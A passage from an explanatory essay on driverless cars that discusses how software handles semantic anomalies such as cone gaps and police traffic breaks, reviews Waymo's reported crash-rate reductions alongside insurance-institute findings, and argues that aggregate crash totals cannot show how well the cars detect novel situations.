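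The cars' behaviour fits more than one explanation. The software may have failed to detect that the road was closed, or it may have detected the closure but wrongly assessed the road as passable. These two faults would need different repairs.

In either case, detecting unnamed obstacles is little help. A gap between two traffic cones is free space that a car can drive through without touching anything, but the cones mean that it is off limits. In the traffic break, each patrol car is an ordinary vehicle moving slowly, which a driver would normally overtake. These are semantic anomalies, like the traffic lights on a truck that confused a Tesla. To detect them, a car has to represent how the parts of the scene relate.

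This is where the comprehension claim looks most plausible on the road. A system that understood why officers were holding back traffic would already know most of what it needed to do, which is to stay behind them. Even so, a cruder rule might be enough, such as slowing down and requesting help whenever several police vehicles or a line of cones appeared on a freeway. A car following that rule would request help too often, and the rule would cover only the arrangements its engineers had thought of.

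### What the crash rates measure

Individual failures should be weighed against the distance the cars have driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes a September statement in which the company claimed 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,025. The comparison is with human drivers in the same areas and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

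The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This figure is smaller than Waymo's but doesn't contradict it, because it covers a different set of crashes.

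According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate comparable rates for the others. The institute's researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes.

Even so, these numbers are strong evidence that Waymo's whole system is safer than human drivers where it operates. That system includes sensors, maps, remote staff and the company's choice of roads, as well as any novelty detection the software performs. The numbers challenge the view that a car must understand the open world before it can be safer than people.

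Crash totals do not show how well driverless cars detect novelty, because most human crashes have nothing to do with novelty. People drive drunk, fall asleep and look at their phones. Suppose that, of every 100 injury crashes by human drivers, 95 happen in familiar situations and 5 in unfamiliar ones. If driverless cars had 9 of each over the same distance, they would have 82% fewer crashes overall but nearly twice as many in unfamiliar situations. The real split could be much better than this, but the total is not enough to work it out.

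A novel situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up only about three times in Waymo's whole record, and one involving vehicles introduced next year would not have come up at all. The injury rate also leaves out failures that happen to hurt nobody, as when cars drove into the closure on Route 101 but hit nothing.

To measure novelty detection itself, reviewers would have to take a random sample of ordinary driving, mark the situations that were new to the software, and count how many it had flagged. They would need to include situations that the car passed without incident, because a car that mistakes an electric unicyclist for a pedestrian will usually still pass safely.
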